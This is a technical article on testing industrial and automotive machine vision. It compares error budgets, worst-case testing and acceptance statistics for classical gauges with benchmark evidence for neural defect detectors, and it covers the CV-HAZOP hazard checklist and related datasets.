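Even if the parts are fully independent, the 10,000 results give only an average for one factory, and that average may not hold in a second factory with poorer light. In the 1992 paper, Haralick proposed instead measuring error as a function of the conditions.

In this protocol, engineers vary the object's position and other incidental features at random over their permitted ranges and average the results. They set the conditions that degrade an image, such as noise, low contrast and occlusion (something covering part of the object), at regular steps. They do the same with the software's settings, such as thresholds. Because the combinations soon outnumber the images anyone can practically collect, Haralick suggested a Latin square. Five levels each of noise, contrast and occlusion make 125 combinations, but a Latin square needs only 25, chosen so that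 every pair of levels from two different conditions occurs exactly once. The engineers then fit an equation that gives the expected error for any combination.

A simple case shows how such an equation saves tests. Suppose software decides whether a spot is white cap or dark background, using a threshold halfway between the two. The contrast c is the difference in brightness, and the noise has a standard deviation σ. The software errs when noise pushes the reading more than c/2 in the wrong direction. If the noise follows a bell curve, the error rate is

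e = Φ(−c/2σ)

where Φ(−x) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies more than x standard deviations below its mean. With a contrast of 60 and noise of 10, the threshold is three standard deviations away and the error rate is 0.13%. With a contrast of 40, it is 2.3%. Only the ratio of contrast to noise matters, so a contrast of 30 with noise of 5 also gives 0.13%. Haralick recommended testing hypotheses of exactly this form. If this one survives, a single series of tests over the ratio can replace a whole grid of contrasts and noise levels.

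The equation also predicts error rates for untested conditions, such as 0.62% for a contrast of 50 and noise of 10. It can predict the average error rate in another factory too. If the noise is always 10 and the contrast is 60 for 90% of bottles and 40 for the rest, the average error rate is 0.35%. In a factory where half the bottles have the lower contrast, it is 1.2%. The buyer can calculate this from how often each contrast occurs there, without another 10,000 labelled images.

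Haralick hoped that engineers could predict a whole system's performance by linking such functions, for example by feeding the errors of an edge finder into the function for the next step. But he warned that algorithms that are nearly perfect when every measurement is slightly noisy often fail when a few measurements are badly wrong, for instance when something covers part of an edge. A curve fitted to results under slight noise therefore cannot predict the effect of occlusion, which has to be a separate variable.

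Engineers can follow the same protocol for a neural network and fit a curve to its errors. But the bell-curve equation above came from the threshold rule, so the tests only had to confirm it. With a network, engineers would be guessing that only the ratio of contrast to noise matters, and they would need to test more combinations of the two to find out whether they were right.

### The German guideline

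Three German engineering and industry associations, VDI, VDE and VDMA, publish guideline 2632 on machine vision. Part 3, VDI/VDE/VDMA's *Industrielle Bildverarbeitung* (2017), covers the acceptance of systems that sort good parts from bad. Buyer and supplier define two rates in the specification, agree limits for them, and test them at acceptance. The slip-through rate is for bad parts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is for good parts that it rejects. The test parts can come from a catalogue of samples or from running production, according to VDI's *Tipps für die Bewertung von Bildverarbeitungssystemen* (2017). A catalogue can include many rare defects, while running production supplies parts in their real proportions.

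Part 3.1, published under the same main title (VDI/VDE/VDMA, 2020), describes four ways to carry out the test. Two use only the system's decisions, as Haralick did. One of these two is a hypothesis test, and an annex shows how to calculate its sample size and the maximum number of errors allowed.

A calculation of this kind usually starts from two error rates and two risks. Suppose the buyer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a machine that errs once in 1,000 parts, and the seller wants at least a 95% chance that a machine that errs once in 5,000 will pass. Testing about 9,200 parts and allowing up to four errors satisfies both. If the seller's machine errs once in 2,000 parts, only twice as good as the buyer's limit, the same risks require testing about 31,400 parts and allowing up to 22 errors. Unlike Haralick's method, this one needs no prior, but the buyer and seller have to agree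 on what counts as a clearly good machine.

The other two methods in Part 3.1 use the measurements behind the decisions, and one has a version for small numbers of parts. Using measurements can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, as the bottle cap check shows. Caps have an average reading of 200, and the check rejects any cap with a reading of 120 or less. Suppose the readings from 50 caps have a standard deviation of 20. The threshold is then four standard deviations below the mean, so if the readings follow a bell curve, the check would reject about 3 in 100,000 caps. Fifty caps give only an estimate of the standard deviation, but even if the true value were 25, the check would reject about 7 in 10,000. If the buyer had recorded only that all 50 caps passed, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 6% on the rejection rate.

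The reduction in test data depends on the measurements following the bell curve even far from the average. A cap with a black smear across it does not follow the same curve as the other 50, and the smear is the kind of large, rare disturbance that Haralick warned about.

Part 3.1 applies only to systems with constant classification limits and excludes those that change their own classification during use. The hypothesis test therefore applies to a neural network with fixed weights in the same way as to a classical system.

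The methods of Part 3.1 are impractical in flat steel production, according to Part 4.2 of the guideline (2024). VDI/VDE/VDMA note that an inspection system finds so many marks on the steel that nobody can assign a true class to each one, and that the classes often lack features that clearly separate them. A mill also cannot set samples aside to measure again later. Under Part 4.2, specialists therefore judge a selection of the marks, and the binomial distribution gives the accuracy of the resulting estimate for a given sample size.

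## Factory inspection: an edge-measuring gauge and a learned defect detector

Haralick's acceptance test counts an inspection machine's mistakes without considering how it works. Engineers who build a camera gauge, which measures the size of a part from its image, can do much of the evaluation before they run such a test. They list the sources of error, calculate how large each error can become, and choose a lamp, lens and part holder that keep each one within a limit. Engineers have no such list for a neural network that detects scratches and dents.

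### Locating an edge to a fraction of a pixel

Suppose a gauge checks steel shafts that must be 20 mm in diameter, give or take 50 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). A lamp behind the shaft makes it appear as a silhouette. The image covers 25 mm with 2,500 pixels, so one pixel corresponds to 10 µm.

The lens spreads the change from dark to light over several pixels, and the software places the edge where the brightness crosses a threshold T. Near the true edge x₀, the brightness at position x is roughly

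g(x) = T + s(x − x₀)

where s is the slope in grey levels per pixel. If noise adds δ grey levels, the crossing point moves by δ/s. The error in the edge position is therefore the noise divided by the slope. With noise of 2 grey levels and a slope of 40 per pixel, it is 0.05 pixel. The edge runs through many rows of the image, and if the noise in 100 rows is independent, averaging them divides the error by √100, leaving 0.005 pixel, or 0.05 µm.

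In *Analytical and Empirical Performance Evaluation of Subpixel Line and Edge Detection*, Steger derived formulas for how noise affects edge position. He found that the formulas held very well on synthetic images and that accuracy better than a tenth of a pixel was possible on real images.

Averaging removes only errors that differ from row to row. Most of a gauge's errors shift every row together, so they need separate limits.

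### The error budget

An error budget lists each source of error and the most it can contribute. Poyraz, Dirik and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diameter Measurement Accuracy in Machine Vision Applications*, name the lens, sensor, lighting, alignment, focus, external noise and measuring software as sources of error. The figures below are illustrative, but an engineer could calculate each one before building the gauge.

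| Source of error | Limit | Largest effect on the diameter | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2 grey levels, averaged over 100 rows | 0.4 µm (three standard deviations) | Bright lamp, low camera gain |
| Pixel size | Bias of 0.05 pixel at each edge | 1.0 µm | Choice of camera and magnification |
| Lens | Shaft moves 0.5 mm towards or away from the camera | 0.9 µm | Telecentric lens, V-shaped holder |
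| Lamp and focus | Lamp 2% dimmer, slope halved by blur | 2.2 µm | Regulated lamp, locked focus ring |
| Temperature | 15 to 25 °C | 1.2 µm | Air conditioning, thermometer |
| Total | | 5.7 µm | |

The choice of lens matters most. With an ordinary lens 200 mm away, moving the shaft 0.5 mm closer makes it look 0.25% larger, an error of 50 µm, which equals the whole permitted deviation. A telecentric lens accepts only rays that are nearly parallel to its axis, so apparent size hardly depends on distance. If the rays deviate by at most 0.05 degrees, the same movement shifts each edge by at most 0.44 µm.

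The lamp and the focus share a row because each makes the other's effect worse. Suppose the background has a brightness of 200 and the shaft 20, with a fixed threshold halfway between them at 110. If the lamp dims by 2%, the halfway point falls to 107.8. The threshold is now 2.2 levels too high, so the software places each edge slightly too far out. The shift is about 0.06 pixel for a sharp edge, but 0.11 pixel if blur halves the edge's slope. Blur had more effect than noise on the five edge-finding methods compared in *Subpixel Edge Localization Based on Converted Intensity Summation under Stable Edge Region* (2025).

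The effect of temperature is simpler. Steel expands by about 11.5 millionths of its size per degree Celsius, so a 20 mm shaft grows by 0.23 µm for each degree above 20 °C, the standard temperature for engineering drawings.

The rows add up to 5.7 µm if every error reaches its limit in the same direction. To allow for this, the factory can set the gauge to accept only shafts that measure within 44 µm of the target instead of 50. Within the stated limits, a bad shaft could then pass only if the noise error were unusually large. The software can also check the lamp in every image by measuring the bright background, and skip measuring the shaft if the lamp has dimmed by more than 2%.

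These checks also help when part of the gauge wears out. Brennan, who runs a company that builds inspection systems, describes how a technician replaces a failed camera in a classical system. The technician checks for changes in illumination with a brightness histogram and in focus with a line pattern, and corrects for perspective and lens distortion with a calibration card.

A budget can still leave something out. Poyraz and colleagues used a telecentric lens and the usual method of converting pixels to millimetres, which is to measure one reference part and divide its known diameter by its width in pixels. They calibrated on a 5 mm glass gauge and then measured others from 1 to 12 mm. The error grew as the diameter moved away from 5 mm, in much the same way for all three edge-finding algorithms. A constant offset would produce this pattern. If every part looks narrower by b, and the reference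 part has diameter D₀, the error for a part of diameter D is

b × (D − D₀) / (D₀ − b)

An offset of 10 µm causes no error at a diameter of 5 mm but an error of 14 µm at 12 mm. Poyraz and colleagues found errors of 13 to 114 µm across their glass and metal parts, and reduced them to 1 to 2 µm by calibrating on several reference parts. A few parts were enough because the error changes smoothly with diameter.

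### A study of 90 measurements

Before a factory relies on a gauge, it usually runs a repeatability study. Three people each measure ten parts three times, which makes 90 measurements. Analysts then split the variation into three sources: repeated measurements of one part by one person, differences between people, and differences between parts. The car industry commonly accepts a gauge if the first two sources together take up less than 10% of the tolerance, and rejects it above 30%. With an automatic gauge, people affect the result only by how they load the part, so a factory may compare shifts or part holders instead.

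As with the brightness readings from 50 bottle caps, a small sample gives more information when it records measurements instead of passes and failures. The study contains 30 groups of three repeats, and each group provides two independent comparisons, for a total of 60. That is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true standard deviation is at most 18% above the estimate. If the estimate is 0.5 µm, the true value is therefore at most about 0.6 µm, and a band six standard deviations wide is less than 4% of the 100 µm between the smallest and largest permitted shaft.

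The study covers only the conditions on the day it was run. If the workshop is hot or the lamp is ageing, the factory relies on the error budget or on tests under those conditions.

### Testing at the worst corner

Suppose a customer wants direct evidence that the gauge makes fewer than one wrong decision in 1,000, in every permitted condition. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the dimming of the lamp, the blur and the movement of the shaft, and let e be the error rate. If e never falls when one of the three increases, then for every combination within the limits L₁, L₂ and L₃,

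e(x₁, x₂, x₃) ≤ e(L₁, L₂, L₃)

As with the bottle-cap check, engineers can therefore limit testing to the worst corner of the permitted range, where all three conditions are at their limits. If 3,000 tests there produce no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1% throughout the range.

If engineers don't know how blur, movement and the lamp affect errors, ten levels of each make 1,000 combinations to test, and 3,000 tests of each combination make 3 million. Being 95% confident that all 1,000 error bounds hold at once takes about 9.9 million tests. The worst-corner test needs no such increase, because the bound at the worst combination also applies to all the others. If engineers know that errors rise with blur and movement but don't know the effect of the lamp, they can test the worst blur and movement at each of ten lamp levels, which takes 30,000 tests.

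Engineers have to choose the corner carefully, because errors can cancel. A dim lamp makes the shaft look larger, while cold actually shrinks it, so a test in dim light and a cold room would understate the gauge's error. The measured diameter rises steadily with both dimming and temperature, so it is largest at the corner with a dim lamp and a hot shaft and smallest at the corner with a fresh lamp and a cold shaft. Testing both corners takes 6,000 shafts.

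Glare violates this assumption because its effect is not always greatest at the largest tilt. A polished shaft reflects light into the camera only at certain angles. If the holder lets the shaft tilt by up to 5 degrees, a reflection might appear at 2 degrees and be gone at 5, so 3,000 tests at 5 degrees would miss it. None of the three axes represents a drop of oil or a metal chip on the edge.

Engineers can reduce glare with shields and a lamp whose rays are nearly parallel. They can also have the software compare the edge's position across rows. Noise scatters the edge in each row with a standard deviation of only 0.05 pixel, so an edge point 0.5 pixel off a straight line is ten standard deviations out, and the software can skip measuring that shaft. This check fails if the glare shifts the edge by the same amount in every row.

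### Learning what a good part looks like

The gauge would accept a shaft of the right diameter even if it had a deep scratch along it. To find surface defects with classical methods, engineers try to light each part so that defects look dark and everything else looks light. The software then rejects any part with a dark spot above a certain size. Turek (2022) points out in *The Place for Deep Learning in Industrial Machine Vision* that engineers know what each step of such a program should do and can see whether it works. They can often establish that an inspection is feasible by testing only the steps they are unsure about.

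Many surfaces can't be inspected with such a simple rule. Turek gives the example of a bottle with transparent defects, where lighting that darkens the defects also darkens good glass. Wood, fabric and complex surfaces cause similar problems. A neural network can learn to tell harmless dark areas from defects, but Turek notes that feasibility testing then costs more because engineers can take fewer shortcuts.

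*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) observes that manufacturers can hardly identify every possible defect before production starts. Researchers have therefore developed anomaly detectors, which train only on images of good parts and flag whatever looks different. PatchCore, for example, uses a pretrained network to turn small patches of good images into lists of numbers, which it stores. It gives a patch in a new image a high anomaly score if the patch's list is far from every stored list. INP-Former learns to reconstruct normal appearance and gives high scores to areas it reconstructs badly.

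For several years the standard test for learned defect detectors was MVTec AD, which MVTec researchers released in 2019. According to *MIAD* (2022), it covers 15 products and materials, with 3,629 good images for training. The test set has 467 good images and 1,258 defective ones, showing 73 types of defect. Researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that a random defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a random good one, which is 50% for guessing. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained the INP-Former detector and confirmed its published score of 99.7%.

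A score like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because each product has its own small test. The figures in *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) imply that the toothbrush test has 12 good images and 30 defective ones. INP-Former separated the two groups perfectly. But even with a cut-off fixed in advance, making no errors on 12 good toothbrushes would be compatible with rejecting 22% of good ones, and making no errors on 30 defective toothbrushes would be compatible with missing almost 10% of defects.

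AUROC also leaves out the choice of cut-off. Liang and Osorio Rivera pooled all the products and set a cut-off two standard deviations above the average score of the good images. Only 63.6% of the 250 images with the smallest defects scored above it.

### The same parts under different lamps

By 2025 the best detectors differed by less than one percentage point on the old benchmarks. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a harder benchmark, with more than 8,000 images across eight scenarios: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, glass vials, wall plugs and walnuts.

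The design lets researchers isolate the effect of lighting. All training images use regular lighting. One test set uses the same lighting, and another, according to MVTec, shows the same scenes as the first test set under varied lighting. Each object has four to six lighting conditions, including underexposure, overexposure and additional lamps. The answers for both test sets are secret. Entrants in a 2025 competition based on the dataset could also submit results only twice a week, and both restrictions made it harder to tune a detector to the test.

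INP-Former's AUROC fell from 99.7% on MVTec AD to 63.4% on the public part of MVTec AD 2, even after retraining on the new objects. Most of that drop need not come from lighting, because the objects and defects are harder too. The two secret test sets give a fairer comparison. They use the F1 score, which combines precision P (the fraction of flagged pixels that are really defective) and recall R (the fraction of defective pixels that the detector flags):

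F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives results from the 2025 competition and from Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, an entry for the following year's competition.

| Detector | F1, regular lighting | F1, varied lighting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| RoBiS (second in 2025) | 51.0% | 46.5% | 9% |
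| ISVL (winner in 2025) | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |

EfficientAD and MSFlow lost about half their scores when only the lighting changed. PatchCore's score fell little because it was already low, probably due to a badly chosen cut-off. On a measure that needs no cut-off, PatchCore scored almost the same as EfficientAD under regular lighting.

The later systems are far better and lose much less when the lighting changes. To prepare for such changes, SuperADD randomly scales the brightness of its training images by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2. However, *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) cites a warning from RobustAD, another benchmark, that robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to real ones. The lighting changes in MVTec AD 2 are real, so SuperADD's 5% loss is direct evidence of how well it handles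 them, though only for those lamps and objects.

The averages combine very different results for different objects. SuperADD's F1 score for fabric fell only from 88.5% to 86.1%, but for cans it fell from 11.6% to 0.4%. Roming and colleagues also report that SuperADD often failed to detect thin scratches on metal, a single hair in fruit jelly, and missing parts such as the contents of an empty vial.

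### No known worst corner for the network

Engineers could use the worst-corner method on such a detector only if they knew which lighting was worst. Liang and Osorio Rivera broke down INP-Former's results by lighting condition and found that underexposure lowered its average AUROC by 4.0 points, while overexposure raised it by 1.1. One unusual lighting condition, used only for vials, raised AUROC by 12 points but made the detector worse at outlining the defects.

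Whether underexposure improves or worsens detection can even depend on a setting inside the network. INP-Former summarises the normal parts of each image in a few "prototypes", six by default. With six prototypes, its AUROC for cans rose from 56% under regular lighting to 66% on underexposed images. With one prototype, it fell from 51% to 42%.

These differences may be due to chance. Each lighting condition had only 12 good cans and 15 defective ones, so an AUROC near 56% has a standard error of about 11 points. Reducing that to one point would take about 3,400 cans in each condition. The data therefore do not prove that darkness helps one version of the network and harms the other. But they also do not show performance falling steadily as the light dims, and without that pattern, a test under the dimmest lamp cannot replace tests under the other lighting conditions.

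A few images from a new batch can restore some of the lost performance. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses up to eight images of parts confirmed to be good. At each position in the image, the method finds how these images differ from one another and removes those differences from later images before the detector scores them. With eight images per batch, PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on AeBAD-S, a dataset in which the background, lighting and viewpoint change.

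The eight images serve roughly the same purpose for the detector as reference parts do for the gauge. They don't test the result, since even inspecting eight new parts without an error would only put an upper bound of 31% on the error rate.

### Controlled lighting helps networks too

Factories can control the images a network receives, just as they do for a gauge. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds of MVTec AD with random textures, and the performance of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. On *Kaputt* (2025), a large image collection with uncontrolled items and poses, anomaly detectors reached an AUROC of at most 57%. Networks trained on many examples of defects reached 94%, though they struggled with items such as those printed with a picture of a hole.

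The same dependence makes laboratory results a poor guide to performance in factories with looser control. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the car-parts supplier Valeo and at Intel, reports that new methods often fail in production and that popular datasets usually come from controlled laboratories and contain artificial defects.

Controlling the conditions also reduces the number of tests, even if nobody understands the network. If a regulated lamp keeps the light at one of the ten levels in the earlier example, the 1,000 combinations fall to 100, and the 3 million tests fall to 300,000. Fixing the focus and position as well leaves one combination and 3,000 tests. If the factory later wants to widen a limit, an engineer can recalculate the gauge's budget and test one or two new corners, but the network must be tested on every newly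 permitted combination.

Eckstein, in *Deep learning in the field of machine vision*, suggests combining classical and neural methods by using classical software to orient each part correctly, so that the network has to judge only a small area of the image. Brennan considers networks generally more adaptable than classical systems to small changes in the surroundings, but advises users to retest them with a replacement camera and with poorer light and focus. To check quickly what a network has learned, he suggests running a good part, damaging it, and running it again. If the network rejects the part only after the damage, it has probably responded to the damage and not to something incidental, such as the part's serial number.

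Lamps and part holders cannot limit the variety of defects. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% of each of the 73 defect types in MVTec AD would take about 300 examples of each type, or 21,900 defective parts. The dataset has 1,258, about 17 per type. A rule that rejects every large dark spot needs fewer examples because it treats dark burns, dents and stains alike. Engineers still have to show that each kind of defect looks dark under the lamp, which may not be possible for a transparent flaw in a bottle or a hair in fruit jelly.

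## CV-HAZOP: a checklist of what can go wrong in an image

An error budget covers only the errors that someone thought to list. The shaft gauge's budget had no row for oil on the edge, and the engineer who designed the bottle-cap check might never think of foam. Chemical engineers have the same problem with pipes and valves, and they developed a systematic way to list what can go wrong, called the hazard and operability study (HAZOP).

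*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) describes how HAZOP began with engineers taking the properties of a flow through a pipe, such as volume and pressure, and combining each with guide words such as "more" and "less". For every combination, experts work out what it would mean in the plant and what would follow. "More pressure" might mean that a valve has stuck shut, and the pipe might burst.

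Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied the method to machine vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They wanted a list of the situations that a test set should contain, because testing every possible image is impossible. Even for a small greyscale picture of 640 × 480 pixels, there are about 10^739,811 possible images.

### Guide words for a camera

CV-HAZOP divides the path of information from the light source to the software's answer into seven locations: light sources, the medium (such as air or fog), a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. A hazard is anything that causes information to be lost along this path.

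The seven locations have 52 parameters in all. Those for the medium are transparency, colour spectrum, texture, particles, and wave properties such as polarisation. The study used 17 guide words. Seven are standard in any HAZOP: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, and other than. The other ten, such as "close", "spatially periodic" and "faster", cover space and time.

That makes 884 combinations. The four authors and six other contributors worked on them for a year. Several people went through each location separately, then compared results. Some combinations made no sense ("close" does not apply to a camera's electronics), while others produced several hazards. The final list had 947 entries. Here are five of them, simplified.

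| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Medium, particles | Faster | Particles move faster than expected | Blurred particles hide the scene |
| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | Software finds no reliable match between two cameras |
| Objects, positions | Spatially periodic | Similar objects form a regular pattern | Software confuses one object with another |
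| Algorithm, models | Part of | The system's models are incomplete | Detection errors |

Several of these entries matter most in stereo vision, where software compares the pictures from two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. If the shift is d pixels, the cameras are a distance B apart and the focal length is f pixels, the object's distance is

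Z = f × B / d

With f = 700 and B = 0.5 m, a shift of 35 pixels means that the object is 10 m away.

The software measures the shift by taking a small patch from one picture and looking for the same patch in the other. On a blank wall all patches look alike, so the software cannot tell which one matches. Strong light can have the same effect on a patterned wall, because pixel values cannot exceed 255 and the pattern becomes uniform white.

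Railings cause a different error. Railings 10 cm apart and 10 m away repeat every 7 pixels. If the software matches one railing with its neighbour, it measures a shift of 28 or 42 pixels instead of 35 and calculates a distance of 12.5 m or 8.3 m. An engineer who knows the matching rule can calculate this error for any spacing and confirm it with a few photographs.

The guide words would also help with the bottle caps. Applying "as well as" to the object in the rectangle means listing what could be there besides a cap, such as foam.

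### Which situations the test sets contained

Zendel and colleagues then used the list to examine three popular stereo test sets, two of indoor scenes from Middlebury and one of streets filmed from a car, from KITTI. Six vision experts went through the 947 entries. They ruled out 552 as irrelevant to the task and set aside 106 that nobody could check from the images alone. For each of the remaining 289, they looked for at least one example in each test set.

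| Test set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The number of images was a poor guide to how many hazards a dataset covered. Middlebury's newer set has fewer image pairs than the older one but contains many more hazards. KITTI has over eight times as many pairs as the newer Middlebury set but only a third more hazards. Most of the hazards the experts found involved too much or too little light, missing texture, or one object hiding another. All three sets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor.

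In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise with a list of 117 hazards specific to stereo vision. The details are in Zendel's thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), which reprints the study. The analysts found 48 of the hazards in five families of datasets and reported that 50 appeared in none of them. They disputed some of the others or could not use the images. Middlebury, with about 60 usable images, covered 14 hazards, while Sintel, with 1,064 frames from an animated film, covered 16. The hazards missing from every dataset included a cracked lens, one camera out of focus, and a lamp whose reflection lies on the same image line as the lamp. Zendel and colleagues concluded that new datasets should become harder and more varied "but not necessarily" larger.

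A coverage percentage depends heavily on the counting rules. KITTI contained 26% of the relevant hazards in the first study but only 12% in the second, even though the second also included a newer edition of KITTI. The first study's list left more to each analyst's interpretation. In the second study, a hazard also counted only if it filled a reasonable part of the image, such as 1/64, where the true distances were known.

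### Errors in the marked areas

If the experts chose well, software should do worse in the parts of an image where they found hazards. Zendel and colleagues outlined these areas and ran six stereo algorithms, all with hand-designed matching rules, on the images. They counted a pixel as wrong if the algorithm's estimate of its shift was off by more than two pixels or if the algorithm gave no answer.

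Zendel's thesis includes a revised version of this analysis from 2017. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and test set, the error rate was higher in the marked areas than in the images as a whole. The ratio of the two rates ranged from 1.07 to 2.31, with a median of about 1.6. Boxes of the same size placed at random in the same images had roughly the average error rate, so the small size of the marked areas does not explain their higher error rate. For one of the six algorithms, however, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

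The KITTI results are weaker evidence than the others. KITTI's true distances come from a laser scanner, which also fails on reflections, glass and very dark surfaces. The scanner supplied distances for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the marked areas, so the test left out many of the pixels where errors were most likely.

### What one image per hazard can prove

Engineers can use the list to decide which test images to look for, and any hazard without an image gives them a rough specification for a new one. But one image per hazard provides very little evidence about the error rate. With a single test, the equation behind the rule of three becomes 1 − p = 0.05, so one correct answer is compatible with an error rate of up to 95% under that hazard. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 for each of the 289 hazards takes about 300 images per hazard, or 86,700 in total, not counting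 combinations of hazards.

Zendel and colleagues acknowledged that a proper evaluation would need a larger sample. They wrote that an ideal test set would increase each hazard step by step until the algorithm fails, much as Haralick proposed for noise and contrast.

A test set filled with hazards is also not a representative sample, so its average error will usually be higher than the error in use. It can still be useful for comparing algorithms. In the 2017 study, 13 Sintel frames with hazards distinguished algorithms about as well as 13 random frames, and the hazards also helped suggest why each frame was difficult. To estimate the error rate in use, engineers would have to know how often each hazard occurs, which the list does not record.

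Full coverage would mean only that the test set contains every hazard on the list. The experts may have missed some, and Zendel and colleagues planned to add hazards found during tests or in service.

### The same hazards for a neural network

In the summary of a talk, Zendel wrote that deep learning and classical algorithms "need comparable scrutiny" when people create test datasets. This is hard to dispute for hazards in the light, the scene or the camera, because once a pixel has reached its maximum, no software can recover the lost detail. The 2017 study included an algorithm that uses a neural network to compare image patches, and its errors were also concentrated in the frames with hazards.

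Zendel and others released a fuller test, WildDash, in 2018. It uses difficult driving scenes from dashboard cameras around the world, chosen with the help of the checklist. It has 141 ordinary test images and 15 that a good system should report it cannot handle, such as a picture of an aquarium. The researchers grouped the hazards into ten clusters and graded each cluster's hazards in each image as none, low or high.

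They then tested a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. Its score for each class is the number of pixels it correctly assigned to the class, divided by the number that either it or the human annotator assigned to the class. The table gives the average over all classes for six of the ten clusters. The last column is the relative loss from the better of the "none" and "low" scores to the worse of the "low" and "high" scores.

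| Hazard | None | Low | High | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2% | 23.5% | 17.0% | 47% |
| Underexposure | 31.5% | 31.0% | 20.8% | 34% |
| Car's own bonnet in view | 32.9% | 27.8% | 22.4% | 32% |
| Blur | 29.0% | 32.2% | 26.6% | 17% |
| Unusual road surface or covering | 31.0% | 28.6% | 32.8% | 8% |
| Rain, fog, snow and other particles | 30.2% | 29.3% | 29.3% | 3% |

Too much or too little light lowered the network's score, as the experts would have expected. But it scored better with slight blur than with none, and best of all on roads with the most unusual surfaces. A visible bonnet lowered its score ten times as much as rain, fog and snow did, although an expert looking for lost information would probably have expected the weather to do more harm. Some of this may be chance, because each score comes from a fraction of 141 images and the groups show different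 scenes. As with the cans under different lamps, the results do not show errors growing steadily as each hazard gets worse, so testing only the worst grade would not be enough.

Some of the network's errors had causes outside the path from lamp to camera. It scored 19.6% in tunnels and 31.3% in cities, a gap the researchers attributed partly to its training images including few tunnels. When they turned a street scene upside down, the network's labels for the top of the picture conflicted between road and sky. It had apparently learned to associate the bottom of the picture with road. The bottle-cap check also relies on position, but an engineer chose its rectangle and knows about that reliance.

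The choice of training images mattered even more. A network trained on Cityscapes, a collection from Central European cities, scored 63.8% on other Cityscapes images but 15.4% on the WildDash benchmark. The same network design trained on a similar number of images from Mapillary, a worldwide collection, scored 27.4% on WildDash. Using about six times as many Mapillary images raised the score only to 29.8%.

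The checklist has an entry for incomplete models, but it doesn't help a tester decide which images to collect. Molloy and McDermid distinguish three sources of uncertainty in a learned model, which are how well the model fits, the quality of its input data, and whether it is being used outside its intended scope. CV-HAZOP deals mainly with data quality, and pictures like the aquarium test the scope. Neither would necessarily reveal a poor fit, such as a ship detector that responds to water. HAZOP is a method for finding deviations from what the designers intended, and nobody wrote down what the network's internal rules should be.

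WildDash's creators wanted more images for each hazard, especially in the highest grade. The second version, from 2022, has more than 5,000 scenes, partly so that researchers can also train on it. It comes with a method for calculating whether a hazard's effect is statistically significant.

### Finding hazards in laser data

*Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) extended CV-HAZOP to laser scanners, which many driverless vehicles carry alongside cameras. Five experts listed 136 hazards for scanners and linked each to a hazard for stereo cameras, to find conditions in which both sensors might fail together.

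Networks trained on WildDash's hazard labels searched about 41,000 frames of driving data and picked out 3,455. People then checked the laser measurements for each of these. The laser data was badly degraded in 181 of the 639 frames with particles such as fog or spray from wet roads, but in only 4 of the 2,691 overexposed frames. A laser scanner is therefore a much better backup for a camera in glare than in spray. The search saved a great deal of work, but nobody checked the frames the networks passed over, so the number of missed hazards is unknown.

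### Requirements based on what people tolerate

CV-HAZOP lists conditions such as frost and blur but sets no limit on how much of each a system should withstand. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed basing that limit on human vision. They selected 954 of the 1,470 entries in the published list, leaving out those about algorithms, timing and the number of cameras. Of 50 standard ways to alter an image by computer, 45 corresponded to a hazard on the list. They tested eight of these alterations on people, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness.

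The amount of change needs a common scale, because the same increase in brightness can ruin one photograph and improve another. Hu and colleagues used an existing measure of image quality, VIF, which is 1 for a perfect copy and falls towards 0 as visible information disappears. The visual change is

Δ = 1 − VIF

and counts as zero if the alteration is invisible or improves the picture. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. For each alteration, the researchers found the value of Δ at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost on ImageNet photographs, it was 0.84.

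This gives a requirement that a computer can check: for all changes up to the limit, the network must be at least as accurate as it is on the original images. A second requirement is that the network should give the same answers after the change as before. Testing the second requirement needs no labelled images, so large tests take much less work, but a network can pass by being consistently wrong.

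None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close, such as ResNet50, a widely used network whose accuracy fell by only 0.45 percentage points with added noise. Sampling error added another 1.0 point to the upper limit on that drop, enough that even a network with no measured drop would have failed. Other failures were clear. When the contrast changed, one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, fell from 99.4% to 91.3%.

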